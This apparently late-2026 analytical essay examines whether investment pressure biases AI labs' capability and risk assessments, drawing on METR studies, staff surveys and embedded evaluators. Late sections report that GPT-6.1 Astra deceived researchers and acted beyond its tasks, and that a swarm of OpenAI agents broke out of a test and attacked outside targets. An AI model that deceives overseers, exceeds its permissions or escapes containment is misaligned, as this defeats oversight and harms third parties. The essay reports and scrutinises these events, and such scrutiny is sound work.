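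Anthropic forecast in June that, if the trend continued, tasks that take a skilled person days could come within reach during 2026. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so this came true before the deadline. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but it was extending a trend that an outside group had measured, and anybody could check the arithmetic. The forecast looked only half a year ahead, so it was easier than Amodei's or Musk's. It also concerned tasks with clear answers and a success rate of 50%, which few employers would accept from a worker.

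### November 2026

Investment and evidence of AI progress have moved in the same direction for most of the boom, but they briefly diverged in November 2026. Fund managers made their largest one-month cut to technology holdings since 2006, while forecasters became more optimistic about AI's abilities. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed its development. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. Ten days after the update, METR reported faster progress.

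Forecasters' dates moved earlier by at least a year while investors were retreating. If forecasters had merely absorbed the mood of the market, their dates should have moved later, just as stock analysts' forecasts fell when sentiment did. METR's figures measure existing models and don't predict anything, but they show that forecasters had real news about AI to respond to during the retreat.

The episode doesn't show that sentiment had no effect, because a forecast can respond to evidence and to funding at once. Suppose the new evidence alone justified moving a date two years earlier, and a gloomy market pushed it six months later. The forecast would move eighteen months earlier, and the forecaster would appear to have ignored the market. Nobody can calculate the forecast errors yet, because the date in question is the end of 2027.

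The AI Futures Project published its forecast about two days before Bank of America finished polling the fund managers, so the project must have done most of the work in October or earlier, while investors were still keen on technology. The forecast's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. To the extent that the estimate depended on the lab's own figures, any optimism inside the lab would have affected the forecast.

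The investors and the forecasters did not necessarily disagree, since someone can expect AI to replace researchers in 2027 and still think its owners have paid too much for data centres.

Most importantly, the forecasters weren't labs. The AI Futures Project sells no shares, and if anything it has a reputation to protect as the group that named the year 2027. Evidence of how a lab behaves when money is scarce would have to come from a lab that was short of it. Anthropic was not short of money when METR published its report, having held its record share sale the day before.

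## Assessments made inside the labs

A 2025 trial found that skilled people can badly misjudge how much an AI tool helps them, even after using it for weeks. People who work at an AI lab use its models every day, often months before customers do, but that experience may not make them better judges of the models than outside forecasters.

### What programmers believed about their own speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial for METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs from their project, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each job. The 246 jobs took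 about two hours each.

The researchers measured the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative figure means that AI saved time. Before they started, the programmers expected −24%. When they had finished, they believed the figure had been −20%. The measured result was +19%. A job that took 100 minutes without AI should have taken 76 minutes according to their forecast and 80 according to their later belief, but it took 119. They thought they had worked about one and a half times as fast with AI as they really had.

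The measured result came from times the programmers logged themselves for each job, so poor timekeeping doesn't explain the mistake. But nobody does the same job twice under both conditions, so to judge the saving they had to imagine how long the work would have taken otherwise. Outsiders did no better, with machine-learning experts predicting a saving of 38% and economists 39%. The economists were mostly academics, and the programmers weren't judging their own employer's product, so people evidently make this error even without a financial motive. In the test for distortion, the trial is evidence of a large average bias *a*, but it provides no evidence about whether funding makes that bias worse.

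The slowdown found in the first trial is now out of date. Programmers in that trial mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used the editor before. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

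METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back jobs they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Agents have since become much better and far more common, and METR now considers this study design unreliable for measuring their effect.

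METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI had changed their work by about March 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR doubts the size of both figures because people struggle with complex numerical questions. A lab can thus get a large or a modest number from the same person, depending on whether it asks about speed or value.

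### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Anthropic has used its employees' impressions to help decide whether a model is dangerous. One of its capability thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In November 2025, Anthropic described a survey about this threshold in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports the lab's tests of the new model.

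The survey had 18 participants, recruited mainly from the 30 technical employees who made the most use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They spent more than two hours evaluating the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic then asked them how much the model raised their productivity and whether it could completely automate a junior researcher's job. The company would rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half said it could automate the job and the median productivity estimate was below three times normal.

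None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two described it, with caveats, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. The median productivity gain was 100%, or twice normal output, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times normal output, so the model would have failed a rule based on the mean. The median is a sensible choice for a small group with a few very high answers. The other half of the rule was lenient, since Anthropic could have ruled out the threshold even if eight of the 18 had said the model could replace a junior researcher.

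Staff opinion mattered more for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, because the model had passed most of the automated tests. In one test, it made a program for training language models run 34 times as fast, far above the threshold of four times. Another set of tests imitated Anthropic's own research, and a score below 0.6 would have ruled out AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, slightly above Opus 4.5's 0.604. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached AI R&D-4, because it had failed many real tasks that an entry-level researcher would find straightforward.

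That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The employees judged, among other things, whether the model was likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if the tools around it improved modestly.

METR (2026) had already found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Even 16 clear noes would have left much doubt. If 17% of a large workforce would answer yes, 16 people picked at random would still all say no about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). METR nevertheless agreed that the model posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports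 that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic therefore probably reached the right conclusion, but from inadequate evidence.

These surveys could err in either direction. If employees overrate a model's help and still put it below the threshold, that finding is more secure than it looks. The median answer for Opus 4.5 was a doubling of productivity, which would shrink to a gain of about a third if employees overestimated by as much as participants in METR's first trial did. But employees may be reluctant to say that a model could replace a researcher, because they know that a yes could delay a product and because the job is much like their own.

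Estimates of productivity gains rose with later models. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true gain of that size would imply much faster AI progress than its author expected. It asked the company to explain what the figure meant, and preferably to let a third party question the staff. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by October 2026 employees voting with emoji in informal polls put the gain from the most capable internal model at about 12 times. That month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

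Both figures could be right. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f* / *k*)

When *k* is 12 and *f* is about 55%, the whole job goes twice as fast. The remaining 45% could be time spent waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. AI has removed much of that delay, but the extra experiments may not be worth running.

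OpenAI and Google rely more on set tasks. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a model as "High" in self-improvement if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Its system cards report, for instance, whether a model can reproduce code changes that employees made, or diagnose problems that held up a major project for at least a day. Google compares its models with human experts on research-engineering tasks that METR designed, and sets an alert level below each critical level as an early warning. Set tasks leave less room for wishful thinking than a survey does. But models eventually pass them all, as Opus 4.6 nearly did, and the lab must then write harder ones or rely on its employees' opinions.

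### When a high rating is expensive

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the lab may have to tighten security or delay the release. If these consequences influence its assessments, the lab would likely describe the model as more capable in its launch post than in its safety documents.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it advertised the model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself", but according to its system card, the model did not reach the High level for self-improvement. Both statements can be true, because employees had used early versions to find faults in the model's training and to manage its release, which is far less than the High standard of giving every researcher a good engineer. Still, "creating itself" is the kind of phrase LaCroix and colleagues describe, with an exciting everyday meaning and a modest technical one. Incentives alone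 don't easily explain another assessment in the same system card. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for the company, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 makes it possible to compare how the company assessed a capability with a threshold and one without. Anthropic had a threshold for automated research but none for hacking, because it was unsure whether a cyberattack could do catastrophic damage. It reported frankly that the model had solved all 13 web challenges and averaged 93% on a public hacking benchmark, which it judged too easy to remain useful. The model also scored above the cutoff on automated research, where a high rating would have burdened the company, but Anthropic found reasons to conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold. An honest assessor might have written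 the same about a model that was excellent at security puzzles but unreliable as a colleague. Anthropic also added safeguards against hacking that no threshold required.

The clearest gap appeared in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic publicised an eightfold rise in the code its engineers merged. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also urged the whole industry to pause AI development while it was preparing to sell shares. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In August, Brinsa notes, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

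Anthropic was less certain in the report's private version. Brinsa recounts that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

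Anthropic's public wording was defensible, and the company had a reason to stay below 2 because it believed the central estimate was too high. But the wording left out doubts that pointed towards a conclusion worse for the company, as we would expect given the incentive. The gap between June and August is weaker evidence of distortion, because code and research progress differ and the company had warned readers in June not to equate them.

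Labs also write the thresholds against which they assess their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated its definition of the threshold for automated research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that more detailed definitions had replaced simpler ones. A company could use such a revision to move a threshold as its models approached it. In this case the report also addressed a real weakness, since METR had complained in May that Anthropic was ignoring the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

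Part of the August report did not favour Anthropic's share sale, which was three months away. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Emails and memos

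Lawsuits and leaks have made other private assessments public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024. OpenAI responded by publishing some of his emails. In one from December 2018, he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

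The email was more sober than Musk's later public forecasts, but not necessarily more accurate. OpenAI released ChatGPT four years later and became Google's main rival in AI. This didn't properly test Musk's forecast, because OpenAI did raise billions after he made it. Private pessimism can also serve its author's interests as well as public optimism can, and Musk had an interest in this forecast because he had favoured attaching OpenAI to Tesla earlier that year.

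In late 2025 Altman was more cautious in private than in public about competition over the next few months, but not about AI. On 6 November he wrote publicly that OpenAI expected annualised revenue of more than $20 billion by the end of the year and hundreds of billions by 2030. The same month The Information reported on a memo in which he warned employees that Google's progress could cause "temporary economic headwinds" and said he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". He still wanted most of the company's researchers to concentrate on reaching superintelligence.

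Someone writing a memo to thousands of employees also wants to motivate them and has to assume that the memo may leak. OpenAI's internal sales targets for late 2026 turned out to be too high.

These records suggest that lab leaders are franker in private about rivals, money and uncertainty, but not that they secretly think little of their technology. They contain nothing like the Merrill Lynch emails in which analysts disparaged shares they were recommending. This is evidence that the leaders believe their claims rather than deliberately overstate them, but it is weak because litigants and leakers chose which documents the public would see. The papers from Musk's lawsuit were also mostly about who would control and profit from OpenAI, and seldom about what a particular model could do.

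### Employees who own shares

Even sincere beliefs could have a financial cause, because labs pay their employees partly in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. In a 2017 diary entry disclosed in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked himself what would take his wealth to $1 billion. Bénabou's model predicts that people with so much at stake will find it hard to accept bad news about their company, especially while they can't sell their shares.

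Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that outside evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic relied partly on its employees' answers to decide whether Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold, and those employees almost certainly owned shares in the company and depended on it financially.

There is little direct evidence that owning shares changed anyone's opinion of a model. The programmers in METR's first trial overrated AI without owning a stake in the tools, so shareholders in a survey could also overrate it for reasons unrelated to their shares. The evidence from mortgage managers' homes is suggestive, but the managers couldn't test house prices the way a lab researcher can test a model.

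A lab could investigate this inexpensively by asking the same employees about the same model before and after they become free to sell their shares. It could also compare employees who have millions of dollars at stake with recent recruits who have little. Anthropic's stock-market listing provides an opportunity to do this. The company would have to compare people in similar jobs, because long-serving employees own more shares and also know more about the models. It should ask about danger as well as usefulness, because shareholders gain if the model is useful and still far from the threshold.

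### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

Outside evaluators can learn what a lab's employees know without owning shares in the lab. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about the pace of progress. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on both, but each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

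METR went further at Anthropic that autumn, working there from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

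Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep.

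METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8 times the old rate. AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times the old rate if the true overall figure was 1.3, and to 2.6 times if it was 3. The factor of 2 in Anthropic's August report lies well inside that range, so even an evaluator with months of access couldn't say with confidence whether the company was above or below it. News coverage left out much of this doubt. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

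Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible commercial reason, and probably a safety reason too for anyone who fears a race between labs. But it means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Outsiders also can't repeat METR's analysis of the redacted evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

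The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They saw only the internal risk report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. For the study of acceleration, METR saw much more, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which it did extensively. A company that gives reviewers more access has more to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of its openness.

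Anthropic announced narrower limits on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can demand redactions only in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Unlike a bank inspector, METR has no legal power to stay, so it has a reason to be tactful if it wants to be invited back. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, which helps clients adopt Anthropic's models and so has a commercial interest in their reputation.

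OpenAI had long commissioned outside tests of unreleased models. For GPT-5, these included tests of the model's ability to work for long periods on its own, deceive its overseers and attack computer systems. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreed to embed assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication. Even a short delay could keep a critical finding from customers until after a launch, or from investors until after OpenAI's planned 2027 share sale.

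## Whether attention to risk falls when money flows in

Outsiders can judge an AI lab's attention to risk only indirectly, from when it publishes safety reports, how its safety rules change and, sometimes, how long its testers had. By these measures, labs have rushed some tests and weakened some promises since 2023, while investors paid increasing prices for their shares. But in 2026 two labs held back models that customers would have bought.

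### Testing times and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week with newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should have been growing more cautious. The Financial Times had eight sources, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough.

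OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient. When Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story for *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline, because GPT-4 was a large advance on earlier models, while many later releases were small updates. A lab that releases one model a year and tests it for six months does about 180 days of testing. If it instead releases ten models and tests each for two weeks, it does 140 days. The time per model falls by more than 90%, but the total falls by less than a quarter. Some dangers take testers longer than two weeks to find, though, so the shorter tests would miss them.

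Other labs published safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities before the launch. In both cases, people had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the company's report on its risks, though a late report doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor.

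### Looser promises

Days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published the new version of its framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI planned to deal with them through its terms of use and by watching for abuse after release. The framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

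In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It withdrew the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors kept advancing.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, notes that some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

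The conditions about rivals suggest that competition was a more direct cause than the need to please investors. Rising capability would also produce this pattern without any boom. A promise to pause required almost no sacrifice in 2023, when no model was close to a threshold, but a large one as models improved. A company that had never meant to keep the promise would drop it at about that point, and so would a sincere one that now thought pausing alone would achieve nothing.

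Some changes expanded the rules. Google added manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework, and the risks of using models inside the company before release. Several labs published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. A boom that pushed every lab towards carelessness would not explain why Google added manipulation while OpenAI removed it.

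### Two scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it tests a model's risks before release and whether outsiders could repeat the tests. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 2024 to 2025 Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

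Much of the fall in the average comes from changes to the index. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. Those four averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop. The rise in 2024 is equally hard to interpret, because the researchers had begun to ask companies for reports instead of relying only on public information.

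Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped. The paper also found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher on the index, so a low score may partly reflect staff being too busy to write one. Many of the index's indicators, such as the amount of water used to train a model, also have little to do with danger.

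The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* deals with safety more directly. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using public documents and a company survey, with a cut-off of 3 June. The institute averages their grades on a scale where A is 4 and F is 0. The table compares five labs across the July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), December 2025 and July 2026 editions.

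| Lab | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.78 |

The average safety score hardly moved during a year of heavy fundraising. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $852 billion at the end of March 2026, and its safety score rose slightly between the first and last editions. xAI was the exception. Its score nearly halved in the year before SpaceX sold its shares, and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

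A flat score does not rule out a decline, because the institute changed some indicators between editions, and precautions that were adequate for 2025 models may be inadequate for stronger ones. The best grade for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, was D+.

The companies and the institute disagree about what the grades measure. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not answer the survey, and all but Alibaba received an F. Mistral objects in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the method penalises developers who let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Strict reviewers would lower the grades in every edition, though, so their strictness can't explain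 why one lab's score fell while another's rose.

### Models that the labs held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The company gave access to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Outside tests supported the claim that Mythos was unusually capable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. The security company AISLE replied that small, cheap models could recognise some of the same flaws once shown the relevant code. But finding that code is much of the work, so Anthropic still has a lead, though AISLE's result shows it is smaller than it first seemed.

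Five months later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. The company had released three other models that month, so it was not delaying releases in general.

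Both decisions involved a sacrifice, but OpenAI's was modest, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Ordinary quality control might also have stopped the October launch, since few businesses want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its permissions. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after a swarm of its agents broke out of a test and attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. The day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the first of these attacks (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The cancellation may show that OpenAI had learned from the attacks, but it doesn't show that the company had been careful before them.

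Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that he called a listing "ill-advised". He later said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may protect OpenAI from impatient shareholders, but OpenAI did not give up funding by waiting. Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

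### The call to slow down

On 12 September, two months before Anthropic's share sale, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had carried out an attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

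His plan had three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second step needed help from the US government, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

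Altman supported him the same day, saying OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk agreed too (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the government to develop ways of pacing AI.

AI shares fell on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay (Sunil, 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*). Chip makers lost 5.9% in a single session (Scott, 2026, *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call*).

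President Trump rejected the idea. He told reporters on 13 September that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies called the warnings overblown or self-serving. Trump nevertheless presided over a one-page accord on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. It called for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but Trump described it only as "morally binding". Amodei signed it and said it was a start.

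A company gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such a slowdown could even help the leading lab by making it harder for others to catch up. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and had reported two consecutive profitable quarters.

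In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI that improves itself. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following the proposals voluntarily. He said the company had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Outsiders could judge that claim better if Anthropic published an estimate of the revenue it lost each time.

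### Are the warnings marketing?

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tells investors that the company is developing technology that is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns the public about this technology repeats the sales pitch, even while hoping to harm the company.

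Vinsel's idea concerns critics outside a company. An AI lab that warns about its own product makes both the boast and the warning, and it gains directly if investors believe them. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and considers the warnings part of what the company sells.

In April, critics argued that by calling Mythos too dangerous to release, Anthropic was also telling investors that it was better than any model on sale. Altman dismissed the announcement as marketing based on fear, though he had an obvious interest in doing so. By September, he was backing Amodei's warnings. Anthropic had completed its $65 billion private funding round by early June. Neither the timing nor the amount proves that Mythos attracted the money, since the company's sales were also growing extremely fast.

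The usual reply is that a company interested only in money would have sold the model. Withholding it does cost revenue, but the cost may be small beside the amount a lab is raising. Let *C* be the revenue lost and *R* the amount the lab would otherwise raise from selling new shares. The publicity pays for itself if it raises the share price by at least

*g* = *C* / *R*

Suppose, for illustration, that a general release would have raised Anthropic's revenue by a fifth for three months. Its revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so *C* is 0.2 × 3 × 2.7, or about $1.6 billion. With *R* at $65 billion, *g* is about 2.5%, so a slightly higher share price would have covered the loss. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve more customers, and larger if disappointed customers left for good.

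This calculation shows only that withholding Mythos could have been profitable. The company may still have been sincere. Karpf allows for genuine concern but doubts that it governs the company's decisions. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". A defender could answer that the money also pays for safety research, and that a poorer Anthropic would leave the field to less careful rivals. That fits Amodei's stated strategy, but the same argument would justify almost any fundraising.

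Others find the essays sincere. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha writes that Amodei seems to feel obliged to describe what he expects, and notes that he admits where he could be wrong. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), finds the reassurance excessive and frustrating, because Amodei always opens with AI's great potential and asserts that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

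Private records would be the best evidence of sincerity, as they were in the Merrill Lynch case. Emails in which executives mocked the dangers they were publicising would show that the warnings were deliberately overstated. The closest available evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. Days before Amodei's essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed with him and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. Trent treats these statements as part of the build-up to the essay, but Coxon gave up his job two months before Anthropic's share sale, a financial sacrifice that makes a publicity motive less likely.

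The dangers a lab warns about are also evidence of its motives. A lab that warns only to impress investors would be expected to emphasise its models' power and keep quiet about embarrassing failures. Anthropic has disclosed security incidents involving its own models, which fits poorly with that motive, but many of its other warnings, including those about Mythos, describe impressive abilities.

Share prices could show whether warnings work as marketing, whether or not they are meant to. The fall in AI shares in September suggests that calling for a slowdown is bad marketing for the sector. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which was not listed then, and weaker still about warnings like the Mythos announcement, which advertised a model's power without calling for fewer data centres. Now that Anthropic is listed, a researcher could compare its share price with those of other AI companies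 in the hours after each warning. This would take many warnings, because Anthropic's shares move a great deal anyway. *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (Randall, 2026) reports that they fell more than 6% before trading opened on the day after their debut.

Observers could also judge the warnings by whether they continue when Anthropic isn't selling shares, and by whether the company accepts rules that others can enforce. Karpf notes that bank examiners are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. A company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to support penalties it might face.

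### Money, competition or better models

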